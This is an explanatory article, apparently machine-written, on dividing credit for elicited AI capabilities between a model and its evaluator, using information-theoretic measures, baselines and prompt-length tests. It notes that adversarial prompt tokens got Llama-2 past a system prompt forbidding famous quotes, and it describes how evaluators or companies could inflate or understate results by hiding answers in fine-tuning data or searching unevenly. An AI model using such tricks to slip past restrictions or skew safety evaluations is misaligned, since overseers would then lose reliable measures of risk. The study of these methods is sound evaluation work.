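# How much of an elicited AI capability comes from the model and how much from the person eliciting it

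## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show an ability by prompting it, giving it examples or tools, training it a little further (fine-tuning), or letting it try many times. AI companies and outside testers use it to find out what a model could help a malicious user do, such as break into a computer network or make a weapon. The evaluator, the person or team running the test, always supplies something, even if it is only a question. Any success therefore comes from both the model and the evaluator, and often nobody can tell how much each contributed. The bit, a unit from information theory, applies to both contributions, so we can at least state the question in numbers.

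Two invented cases show how widely the model's contribution can vary. In the first, an evaluator pastes a complete 3,000-word laboratory protocol into the prompt and asks the model for a numbered list of steps. An expert gives the list full marks, but the model did little more than reformat the text it was given. In the second, a model fails all of twenty hacking exercises. The evaluator then puts a single solved exercise, unrelated to the twenty, at the top of the prompt, and the model solves fifteen of them. The solved exercise contains none of the fifteen solutions, so they must have come from the model.

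An evaluator who mistakes the copied protocol for an ability of the model raises a false alarm. The company may then hold back a harmless product, even though anyone able to write that prompt already had the recipe. An evaluator who never tries the solved exercise, or who attributes the fifteen successes to the help, gives false reassurance. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability (one the model has but does not show) and an absent one can produce identical scores before any help is given. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas an absent one has to be supplied from outside, which takes more resources, though the amount is easier to predict.

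Help gets into a test by several routes, and evaluators often combine them:

- The prompt can carry instructions, background facts or a whole plan of attack.
- Worked examples in the prompt can convey a format, a method or, if the evaluator is careless, the answer.
- Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its behaviour.
- Tools such as a search engine or a specialist program may do the hard part themselves.
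- Hints during a run steer a model that is stuck. "Try the other server" is a hint.
- Selection adds information even when the evaluator writes nothing: someone who runs a model a thousand times and shows only the best output has made a choice among a thousand.

### Bits and probability

A bit is one yes-or-no choice. An outcome of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to specify, so a coin flip takes 1 bit, picking one door out of eight takes 3, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes just under 10. To specify several independent events, we add their bits, because their probabilities multiply.

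A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits. An informant who reveals the first two digits supplies half of those bits, about 6.6, and leaves 100 possibilities. An informant who reveals only that the code is an even number supplies 1 bit. If the guesser then opens the lock on the first attempt, the bits supplied are a fair measure of the informant's contribution, and the remaining bits measure how much was left to the guesser's luck or knowledge.

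The length of a hint is a poor guide to how much information it provides. Pages of encouragement may provide almost none, while a single example, as Donoway and colleagues stress, can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a set of data. Suppose a model's training has left it with 1,024 equally plausible rules for what the user wants, and one worked answer fits only one of them. That answer removes 10 bits of uncertainty, which is enough to pick out the rule but not to describe it. Writing the rule down might take thousands of bits, and the model already had it. The hacking example works in roughly this way, and this is why a small amount of help can be decisive without being the source of the ability.

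### Kolmogorov complexity

Probabilities require a set of alternatives with a chance attached to each, and a laboratory protocol or a piece of attack software does not come with such a set. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to measure the information in a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops.

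The 18-character Python program print("01"*500000) prints a million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1. At 8 bits a character, the program is 144 bits long. A million digits from coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a much shorter program, because there are too few short programs to produce every string of that length. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

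The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. If y is a random string of 10,000 bits and x is a copy of it, K(x) is about 10,000, while K(x | y) is the few bits needed for an instruction to copy y. If x differs from y in one bit, the program also has to specify the position of that bit, which takes about 13.3 more bits.

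Conditional complexity is enough to distinguish the opening cases. The numbered list has a tiny conditional complexity given the prompt that contains the protocol, even without the model's weights. The fifteen solutions have a large conditional complexity given only the one solved exercise, but a small one given the weights as well. Conditional task complexity, the main measure in the next section, replaces y with the weights and the exact string with a target score.

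K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter. If an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes 100,000 bits, then the shortest A-program for a string of any length is at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest B-program. Theorists call this invariance and tend to regard the constant as harmless, which it is for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But for an evaluator measuring a 50-bit hint, a change of language could alter K by far more than the hint does. The evaluator therefore has to fix the language, or "reference machine", before the measurement and keep it fixed.

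There is also no general method for computing K. Suppose a program of 50,000 bits could return the complexity of any string. With perhaps 1,000 more bits, the program could also go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But the longer program would be a 51,000-bit description of that string, so the string's complexity could not exceed a million bits, and the original program cannot exist.

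Upper bounds, however, are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. If a compression tool shrinks a file to 2.4 million bits, the file's complexity is at most 2.4 million bits plus the size of the decompressor. Evidence from elicitation is one-sided in the same way. An evaluator who gets a dangerous result with 200 bits of help has shown that 200 bits are enough, but a month of failed attempts doesn't rule out a 200-bit prompt that would work.

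K also doesn't count a program's running time, which matters later. Suppose someone has the product of two very large primes. A program of a few hundred bits could print the two factors by trying every divisor, but it would take longer than anyone could wait. The factors therefore have almost no conditional complexity given the product, even though telling someone the factors would help them enormously in practice.

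### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a workable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Instead of all possible programs, the user picks a set of candidate models and a fixed way of encoding them. In the two-part form, which Donoway and colleagues give, the description length of data D under a model M is

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

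where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the model and L(D | M) the number it takes to state the data once the model is known. The best model is the one with the smallest total.

If a bent coin gives 900 heads in 1,000 flips, a model that assumes a fair coin takes almost no bits to describe, but the record of flips then takes 1,000 bits. A model that assumes heads nine times in ten needs 0.15 bits for each head and 3.3 for each tail, so the record takes 469 bits. Stating the proportion takes about 10 more, for a total of 479. A third model could simply list all the flips. The record would then need no additional bits, but the list itself would take 1,000, which saves nothing over the fair-coin model.

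A prompt that contains the answer has the same defect as that list. The model has nothing left to get wrong, but the bits needed to specify the answer now add to the length of the prompt. The two-part sum reflects this because it includes both the prompt's length and the remaining mistakes, whereas an ordinary test score counts only the mistakes.

### From a model's probabilities to a code

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token with probability p ideally takes log2(1/p) bits to encode. Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training, is the average of this quantity over tokens, so a model that predicts text better can also encode it in fewer bits. A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but it is impossible to send a fraction of a binary digit. Arithmetic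 coding solves this problem by encoding the whole message as one number between 0 and 1.

The coder begins with the full interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. For the text "the cat sat", with made-up probabilities and with other words taking up the rest of each interval, the steps might be these:

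| Token | Probability | Interval after this token | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1/4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 2 bits |
| sat | 1/2 | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 1 bit |

The final interval has width 1/16, the product of the three probabilities. Every binary fraction that begins 0.0011 lies inside it, so the four digits 0011 identify the text, which matches the ideal length of log2(16) = 4 bits. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the words. When the numbers work out less neatly, the code exceeds the ideal length by less than 2 bits over the whole message, however long it is.

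A receiver with no language model, who treats all tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary as equally likely, would need 15.6 bits for each word and about 47 for the three. The gap of about 43 bits is the model's contribution to this text. The decoder, the weights and the coded digits together form a program that prints the text, so log2(1/p) is an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity given the weights, apart from a constant for the decoder. This bound applies to one exact wording. If a thousand equally likely wordings would work as well, the evaluator needs about 10 fewer bits to get any one of them.

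### Two earlier attempts to divide the credit

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, faced this problem in genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs. It starts with a population of random programs, scores each on the task, and forms new generations by copying, mutating and recombining the better ones. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) counts at least 76 results that could compete with human work, several of which duplicated patented inventions. An obvious suspicion is that the human had put the invention in beforehand. Koza and co-workers responded with the "artificial-to-intelligence ratio", A/I. *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond* (Sipper, Azaria and colleagues) reports that A is what the automated method delivers and I is the amount of intelligence the human supplies in applying it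 to the problem.

Two automated designs of a Yagi-Uda antenna, which has a row of parallel rods, illustrate the ratio. *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) compares them. In Linden's 1997 run, a person fixed five features in advance: the number of reflectors, the number of directors (the rods in front), that every element was a single straight wire, that the elements were parallel, and that the power fed only one of them. The algorithm then found the spacings and lengths. Koza's genetic programming run found all five features itself, so it produced the same type of antenna with much less decided by a person. The human contribution, I in the ratio, was still not zero, because a person had supplied the drawing commands, including "repeat", and a measure of what counted as a good antenna.

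The definition lacks a unit of measurement. "Five decisions" is about the closest the comparison comes to a number, and there is no rule for how many decisions a drawing command counts as.

Sipper and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that work with a lot of human knowledge built in scores low on A/I because its I is large. They evolved programs for backgammon, chess endgames and a simulated tank battle, and deliberately put in as much human knowledge as they could. For chess, they turned advice from strong players into ready-made functions, such as a test for whether an opponent's piece could be captured without retaliation, and added more after watching earlier generations play. The backgammon program won 62.4% of its games against a standard benchmark program, about ten percentage points better than the best previous method. They would judge such work by whether the difference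 A − I is big enough to matter, since even a small gain over expert knowledge can make a world champion.

For dangerous abilities, the difference between output and input may also be a useful measure. Suppose both quantities could be measured in bits. A system that delivers 100 bits from an input of 10 has a ratio of 10 and adds 90 bits. A system that delivers 1,000 bits from an input of 800 has a ratio of only 1.25 but adds 200 bits. An expert who can already supply the 800 bits gains more from the second system, while an amateur may be able to use only the first. So we need both the ratio and the difference, and both require a unit of measurement, which Koza's definition lacks.

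Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, supplied one. François Chollet, then at Google, was arguing against the habit of judging AI by its skill at chess or video games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, he wrote, developers can "buy" any level of skill, and the score then tells us little about the system's power to generalize. To correct for this he needed to measure how much of a solution a system has at the start, which he called its priors. With δ for the required level of skill (Chollet's own letter is θ), the formula is

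P = ( H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀) ) / H(Sol)

H is Kolmogorov complexity under another letter. Sol is the shortest program that reaches at least skill δ on the task in the final evaluation. IS₀ is the "intelligent system" at time zero, before any training on the task: its stored state, its procedure for generating programs and its procedure for updating itself. H(Sol) is then the full length of the solution, H(Sol | IS₀) is what remains to be specified when the initial system is free, and the numerator is the saving. Division by H(Sol) turns the saving into a share between 0 and 1. If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits and only 50 remain once the system is given, P is 0.95. (Chollet's gloss in words describes the remaining length, which would be 0.05. The formula is the version that fits the name.)

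This is useful for elicitation because irrelevant knowledge, such as a library of poetry, adds almost nothing to a system's score, and because a latent ability counts as present even if the system cannot produce the solution by itself. Chollet calls the matching quantity for what arrives afterwards "experience". It is the drop in the remaining length from each new piece of data, added up over training and also divided by H(Sol). If one worked example cuts the remaining length from 50 bits to 5, it has supplied 0.045 of the solution.

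However, Chollet's purpose was nearly the reverse of a safety evaluator's. His definition of intelligence puts both priors and experience in the denominator, so a system gets less credit for its skill the more it starts with. Someone worried about misuse has no reason to discount what is already in the weights, since anyone who obtains the weights gets that too.

The formula is also hard to apply because it needs two complexities, and we can only find an upper bound on each. The difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true saving. Another problem is that the formula depends on the single shortest solution. A system might contain a longer program that does the task well but gives little help in writing down the shortest one. P would then be low even though the system can already do the task. Conditional task complexity avoids this last problem by accepting any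 program that reaches the target score.

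## Stating what was shown and what counts as help

The evaluator has to state a result exactly before anyone can divide the credit for it, and "the model can hack" is too vague. The calculations from here on use an invented test of 100 hacking exercises. Each exercise is a small program with a security flaw, and anyone who exploits the flaw can read a random code of ten hexadecimal digits, which is 40 bits. The pass mark is 60%. The evaluator writes a 250-token prompt, fine-tunes the model on 40 worked examples and lets it make 16 attempts at each exercise, keeping only the best. With this help, the model passes.

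A blind guess at one code has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so luck cannot explain the pass. But the prompt, the examples and the choice among attempts could each have contributed a lot or almost nothing to it.

### Tasks, scores and program lengths

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide the definitions. The hypothesis in their title holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and that later training only brings this out. Supporters and critics had been arguing past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". The paper replaces both words with the lengths of programs:

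- A **task** T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring rule S(x, y) that grades output y for input x. In the hacking test, the inputs are flawed programs, the outputs are codes, and p describes how the exercises are generated. S is 1 for the right code and 0 for anything else.
- The **score** of a program is its average grade over inputs drawn from p. The program solves the task at **target score** δ if its score is at least δ, which is 0.6 here.
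- **C(T_δ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches δ with nothing else to draw on.
- **C(T_δ | θ)** is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ when it can also read the model's weights, θ.
- The **information the model holds about the task** is the difference between the two lengths:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A "program" here includes everything the evaluator supplies in addition to the weights, such as the prompt, the fine-tuning data and the few lines of code that run the model. The length of any help that works is therefore an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ).

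The score is an average over every exercise that p could produce, so 100 exercises give only an estimate of it. A model with a true score of 55% would get 60 or more out of 100 about 18% of the time. An evaluator who wants to be confident that the model has reached δ needs either more exercises or a result well above δ.

Dividing I by C(T_δ) gives the model's share of the solution:

I(T_δ; θ) / C(T_δ) = 1 − C(T_δ | θ) / C(T_δ)

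If the task takes 50,000 bits from scratch and 2,000 with the weights, the model holds 48,000 bits of information about it and its share is 0.96. The formula for this share has the same form as Chollet's formula for priors, but any program that reaches δ counts. The share can't fall below zero by more than a negligible amount, since a program can ignore the weights. A program with no access to the model could include a compressed copy of the weights, so C(T_δ) is at most C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) plus a small constant. The information I therefore can't exceed K(θ) by more than that constant.

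The share also depends on the target δ. Raising δ never makes either program shorter, but it can lengthen one much more than the other. For example, the model might find common flaws after a brief instruction, while the hardest tenth of the exercises depend on an obscure kind of chip that it has no information about. The help can then be short at δ = 0.6, but at δ = 0.95 it has to include a manual for the chip, and the model's share drops.

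Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I to judge whether publishing a model's weights is safe. They argue that if I is low for an unsafe task, releasing the weights does not make that task easier. But two very different tasks can have the same low I. One might take 300 bits without the weights and 250 with them, and another 1,000,000 without and 999,950 with. The weights save 50 bits on each, but almost anyone can already do the first task and perhaps nobody can do the second. An evaluator should therefore report both lengths as well as the difference.

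There is no good way to measure C(T_δ), because doing so requires finding the shortest program that solves the task without any pre-trained model. Even for grade-school mathematics, such a program has to interpret written English, plan the steps and do the sums, and nobody knows how to write a short one. The program could include a small language model, but three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits. That is a valid upper bound, but it may be thousands of times too high. The paper therefore bases its version of the hypothesis on C(T_δ | θ) alone.

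### Comparing the model with a baseline

An evaluator can ask an easier question, which is how much the model saves someone who already has other tools. The substitute that follows is not in the paper by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, although it uses their definitions. Let B be the baseline, a fixed list of public tools and weaker models. The saving is then

D = C(T_δ | B) − C(T_δ | B, θ)

and the model's share relative to the baseline is D / C(T_δ | B). In the hacking test, B might contain a free vulnerability scanner and an open-weight model from two years ago. One team looks for the shortest help that reaches 60% with those tools, and another does the same with the new model added.

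As with Chollet's formula, the difference between two upper bounds can be too large or too small. Suppose the true lengths are 5,000 bits without the new model and 1,000 with it, a saving of 4,000. If the baseline team stops at 9,000 bits of help and the other team gets down to 1,200, the measured saving is 7,800, nearly double the true saving. If the baseline team reaches 5,100 and the other team stops at 3,500, the measured saving is only 1,600. The error is the baseline team's excess length minus the other team's. Giving both teams the same time, computing power and expertise should reduce it, though the two excesses may still differ. A company that wants its model to look harmless has a reason to search hard for a good baseline and not very hard with its own model.

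The choice of baseline, B, also matters a great deal. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that developers could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two baseline dates. For biological and chemical weapons, it assesses a model's help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI research, it compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet legal requirements, repeats the 2021 wording for biological and chemical threats. These dates may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising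 the *Preparedness Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for an up-to-date baseline, because holding back a model achieves little if an attacker can already download another that does the job. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models. It says most evaluations still don't do so systematically.

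The argument against this comparison is that the baseline rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may then seem to add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new language model with its rivals has some value, but calls it a "slippery slope" to let open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. A company may also know too little about a competitor's model to make the comparison properly.

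The help a model appears to save depends on the baseline. Suppose a task takes 10,000 bits of help with 2021 tools, and four successive models bring this down to 8,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000. Each model saves 2,000 bits compared with its predecessor, but the latest saves 8,000 compared with the 2021 tools. As long as each baseline includes everything in the one before, the savings add up exactly, so a regulator with all four reports could recover the total. Percentages do not add up this way. The last model saves 50% compared with its predecessor and 80% compared with the 2021 tools, and neither figure can be worked out from the other alone.

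For a capability threshold, a baseline fixed at a set date seems better, because otherwise a model could drop back below the threshold merely because a competitor had released something similar. A decision about a particular release also needs the current baseline. Reporting both requires little more than running the test with two lists of tools.

### One artifact or a general skill

The definitions apply to a single object as well as to a skill. If a task has no input and accepts only one string as output, its complexity at a perfect score is that string's Kolmogorov complexity. An evaluator can therefore declare the result to be either "this working exploit" or "exploits for programs of this kind".

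A general skill is better evidence about the model than a single output, because the help given for one exploit can be the exploit itself, while help for a whole distribution of exercises has to work on exercises that nobody has written yet. But some harms need only one artifact. A terrorist with one workable recipe for a toxin doesn't need general skill at making toxins, so an evaluator who worries about such a recipe may have to measure the single case.

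With a single artifact, the exact wording of the declaration can change the answer completely. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026), which measures how much a prompt helps a model produce a declared output, gives an example. A language model proves a conjecture of Paul Erdős without any help. Someone then attaches a random string to the proof, leaving the proof valid, declares the two together to be the artifact, and writes a prompt that contains the string. If the string is 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the string adds about 1,560 bits to the artifact. The prompt supplies nearly all of them, so it gets a high score although it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

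Rafael Pass, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, blames the choice of artifact rather than the measure, which correctly scores the artifact it was given. Where a reliable checking program exists, he would score the program's verdict instead. The model has to produce a proof somewhere in its reasoning, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the artifact is the single word "accepted". Padding can't raise the score because it never appears in the verdict.

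The remedy also helps with honest tests, because two exploits can do the same damage with different variable names. A prompt that only dictates the variable names would gain many bits if the evaluator scored the exact text, but none if the evaluator scored whether the exploit works. The hacking test already has a verdict of this kind, since the code either matches or doesn't. Biology is harder to score, because no program can certify that a laboratory protocol would work, and a panel of experts may give marks for style or miss a fatal error. A checker that accepts bad answers doesn't solve the problem, because the result it certifies is easier to achieve than the one the evaluator declared.

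For artifacts without a checker, Pass proposes having a language model or some other procedure rewrite the output without seeing the prompt. The rewriting is meant to keep the ideas and remove the padding. He leaves testing this to future work. The proposal seems plausible for a proof in prose, but a rewriter that doesn't understand a protocol might also remove a detail the protocol depends on.

### What is free

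Help is anything the evaluator supplies that is neither in the model nor on the list of things that don't count, so a longer list makes the evaluator's contribution look smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as their reference machine and treat every Python library as part of it. They count the script, any data it loads and any weights it adds as help. Excluding libraries is sensible, because code that multiplies matrices shouldn't count as the evaluator's contribution. But as they point out, someone could abuse the rule by putting the whole solution into a library and importing it with one line. The most specialised library they use only compresses text with a language model.

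Even ordinary code can take more bits than a short hint. Their script for running a model with no added prompt takes 2,952 bits, while the one that inserts examples into the prompt takes 3,704. The difference of 752 bits is about 15 times the size of a 50-bit hint. An evaluator who wants to measure hints should leave a standard test script out of the count and include only what goes into it.

System prompts can be abused in a similar way. Pass allows any fixed background text, such as a chat template or standing instructions, to count as part of the model. This is reasonable for an instruction to answer politely, but if the text contains a guide to breaking into web servers, the guide is counted as part of the model's capability rather than as help.

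Web search is harder to classify. If search doesn't count as help, anything on the public web adds only the bits needed to find it, which may be a few words of a query. This is realistic for a malicious user, who has a browser too. If search does count, the evaluator has to include the pages the model retrieves. For tools in general, Pass counts the computation a call uses, on a logarithmic scale, but not the information in the reply, so a database that contained the finished exploit would add very little to the total. Whether to count search depends on the question, but the same rule has to apply to the baseline. Otherwise the evaluator credits the new model with what the search engine contributed.

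An expert's knowledge does not need to be counted separately if it reaches the model only through the prompt, because the evaluator already counts the prompt's text. But an expert who also carries out the model's instructions may repair a wrong step without noticing. The evaluator should say what the person using the model knows. OpenAI does this for its biological and chemical threshold by defining a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", although a chemistry graduate and a hospital technician could both claim to fit that definition.

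### Which version of the model

A developer usually has several versions, or checkpoints, of the same model. One has finished pre-training, later ones have learned to follow instructions, and the released one may also have learned to refuse dangerous requests. The training after pre-training counts as help if θ is the pre-trained checkpoint, but as part of the model if θ is the released one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training cut the program length needed for strong performance by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of θ can matter more than anything in the evaluator's prompt.

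They also note that their models' post-training included training data for two of the tasks, a set of school mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. This may partly explain the drop. Memorised material counts towards I like anything else in the weights. That is correct if the evaluator wants to know what someone gains by obtaining the weights, but misleading if the aim is to learn how the model would do on new problems.

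The right checkpoint is the one the attacker would have. If people can use the model only through a company's website, that is the released version with the company's filters. If the weights are public, it is the published version. If the concern is theft from inside the company, the evaluator may need to test an earlier checkpoint that was not trained to refuse. Refusals can make a released model look less able than its pre-trained version, and help that only overcomes a refusal would then look like a contribution to the hacking.

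### The lookup-table test

Once the evaluator has declared all this, a simple calculation shows whether the help could have contained the answers. It is again a consequence of the definitions and not a published test. To pass the hacking test by copying, a model needs 60 correct codes of 40 bits each. Listed in the order of the exercises, they take

60 × 40 = 2,400 bits.

A clever cheat could use slightly less information. There are about 2^93 ways to choose 60 exercises out of 100, so being free to choose which ones to get right saves at most 93 bits. Keeping the best of 16 attempts saves another 4 bits per code, or 240 in all, because the list can narrow each code to 16 possibilities and the evaluator can pick the right one. The minimum is therefore about 2,070 bits.

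With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 250-token prompt can hold up to 250 × 15.6 = 3,900 bits, which is more than enough. The 40 worked examples could hold about 62,000 bits even if each were only 100 tokens long. If the evaluator wrote the prompt or chose the examples after seeing the exercises, the pass therefore proves little by itself. A careful reader would probably notice a prompt full of hexadecimal digits, but a list is much easier to hide in fine-tuning data.

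The calculation can also show that the evaluator didn't supply the answers. If the help had been only 300 bits, it could not have contained them, even if the evaluator had seen every exercise first. The model, perhaps with free tools, would have had to work out the remaining 1,770 bits or so from the exercises.

More help is acceptable if the evaluator commits to it before anyone draws the exercises. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt and the fine-tuned weights, and an outsider can then generate 100 new exercises. A list written beforehand, however long, has essentially no chance of containing 60 codes that did not yet exist. The choice among 16 attempts has to come afterwards, but it adds at most 4 bits per exercise, or 400 bits in total, which is far too few to supply the codes.

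The new exercises need new flaws as well as new codes. If the outsider reused the old programs and changed only the codes, a note such as "exercise 12: default password on the admin page" would still work, and at 30 bits each, 60 such notes would fit into 1,800 bits. Close variants of old exercises have the same weakness, since one note may work for every variant of an exercise.

Help that is fixed in advance can't contain a list of answers, but the prompt or the 40 examples might still have taught the model a general method of finding flaws. The model would then pass new exercises using a skill it didn't have before it got the help. To distinguish this from a skill already in the weights, the evaluator has to measure how much information the prompt and the examples supplied, which can be far less than the 3,900 and 62,000 bits they can hold.

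## Measuring what a prompt supplied

A prompt's length in bits can be very different from the number of bits of difficulty it removes. A random twelve-character password contains fewer than 80 bits, yet it can open a file of any size. An evaluator needs both numbers because the length limits how much the prompt could have supplied, and the difficulty removed shows whether it helped.

### How many bits the prompt contains

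The 250-token prompt in the hacking test can hold up to 3,900 bits, but only a prompt of randomly chosen tokens would use all of that capacity. Ordinary English is far more predictable, so a language model can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose the model under test needs 3.2 bits per token on average for this prompt, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%. The prompt then contains

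250 × 3.2 = 800 bits.

Anyone with the weights could rebuild the prompt from about 800 bits. The prompt therefore adds about 800 bits to the evaluator's program, and so to the upper bound on C(T_δ | θ).

The lower figure changes the result of the lookup-table test. A list of 60 correct codes takes at least 2,070 bits, so a prompt of 800 bits can't contain it, even if the evaluator wrote the prompt after seeing the exercises. Hiding the list in the choice of words wouldn't help, because at most 2^800 texts can have a probability of 2^-800 or more, and there are far more possible lists than that.

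This argument only works if the evaluator encodes the prompt with the weights from before the fine-tuning. If the 40 worked examples had taught the model the codes, the fine-tuned version would predict them easily, and a prompt full of codes would have a short encoding. The same could happen if the exercises were already in the pre-training data. The length also depends somewhat on which model does the encoding, so the evaluator should name that model in advance. For example, a model that needed 4 bits per token would encode the prompt in 1,000 bits.

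### The shortest prompt that works

The 800 bits may include politeness, repetition and advice the model didn't need. The length of the shortest prompt that works would be a better measure of the necessary help. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) defines a text's prompting complexity as the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a fixed model produce it, assuming the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. "Plausible" means that a person could read the prompt, which rules out arbitrary strings of tokens.

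Cosma illustrates the idea with two people who use the same language model for email. Alice types a few rough notes and has the model expand them into a long, polished message, and Bob replies the same way. The notes alone would be enough for anyone with the same model. The version most relevant to elicitation is "behavioural" prompting complexity, where any output that meets a specification counts, such as an exploit that works.

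Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, prompting complexity is computable in principle, because a model can read only a limited amount of text and someone could try every prompt that fits. In practice this search is infeasible, since there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Prompting complexity also has no invariance theorem, so a text that one model produces from a five-word prompt may be impossible to get from another. This dependence on the model is an advantage for an evaluator who is testing a particular model.

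*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had already used short prompts to decide whether a model has memorised a text. Its adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly. A text from the training data counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The search for this prompt starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the target text more likely. If the text appears, the search starts again with one token fewer. If it doesn't, the search starts again with five more.

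Adding two tokens to the request "Give me a famous quote" was enough to make Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat produce one particular 16-word quotation. When a system prompt forbade famous quotes, the model refused the plain request, but adding nearly the same number of tokens still produced the quotation. In tests on a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, almost half of a set of famous quotes had a ratio above 1, but none of the text the model had never seen did. That text consisted of random token strings and sentences from news articles published after the model's training.

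However, a high ratio doesn't always mean that the weights contain the text. As Schwarzschild and colleagues note, "count from 1 to 1000" produces a long output from a short prompt. A one-line program could do the same without a language model. This is another reason to compare the result with a baseline.

Counting tokens can also understate how much information an unusual prompt supplies. The two extra tokens in the Llama experiment were word fragments that nobody would expect after the request. They carried about 15 bits each, or about 30 bits in total, as much as nine tokens of the plain English in the hacking prompt.

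Two experiments from 2026 shortened ordinary prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) started with a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. A program deleted pieces of the example and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the same formulas for two test requests. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each tested at two randomness settings, the program removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. The share removed ranged from 38.4% to 87.3%, and larger models generally needed less of the example. The program deleted explanatory prose more often than labels and formulas.

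The shortest version, about 29 tokens long, worked for the 70-billion-parameter model used to find it. With randomness switched off, the other models given this version matched less than half of the expected content on average. A version of about 90 tokens, found with a 9-billion-parameter model, gave the others an average score of 96.7%. An evaluator should therefore not assume that the shortest prompt that works for one model is long enough for another.

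In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models shorten 60 machine-generated prompts that averaged 128 words. The new prompts were 4% to 25% of the original length, depending on the model and method, and their outputs scored 0.88 to 0.90 on an automatic measure of similar meaning. At 4%, a typical prompt is about five words long. But the prompts were open-ended requests, for which many answers on the same subject will look similar, whereas a nearly correct code scores nothing in the hacking test. Prompts could also be cut further for the smaller of the two models than for the larger one, the reverse of what Alfageeh and colleagues found, so neither result is a good basis for predicting how much help a new model needs.

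All of these searches find only an upper bound. Deleting pieces can't discover a shorter prompt with different wording, and a rewriting model may miss one. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no method can be fast in every case unless P equals NP. Even for a single question and answer, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete. *Why is prompting hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) studied simple models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, and found that the best prompts can look unintuitive to someone who doesn't know the training data and that even exhaustive search may not identify them reliably. Failing to shorten the 800-bit prompt would therefore be weak evidence that the model needs all of it.

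### How much of the output depends on the prompt

The other approach is to look at the output and ask how much more likely the prompt made it. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, did this to help settle disputes about originality in schools, research and publishing. For a human input x and an output y, they define the human contribution as

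φ = ( I(y) − I(y | x) ) / I(y)

where I(y) is log2(1/p) for the whole output when the model has no input, and I(y | x) is the same quantity when it has x. The numerator is the number of bits the input saves, and the division turns it into a share.

In the example of the pasted laboratory protocol, suppose the numbered list would take 1,200 bits without the protocol and 60 bits with it. Then φ = 1,140/1,200 = 0.95, so the measure correctly attributes nearly everything to the evaluator.

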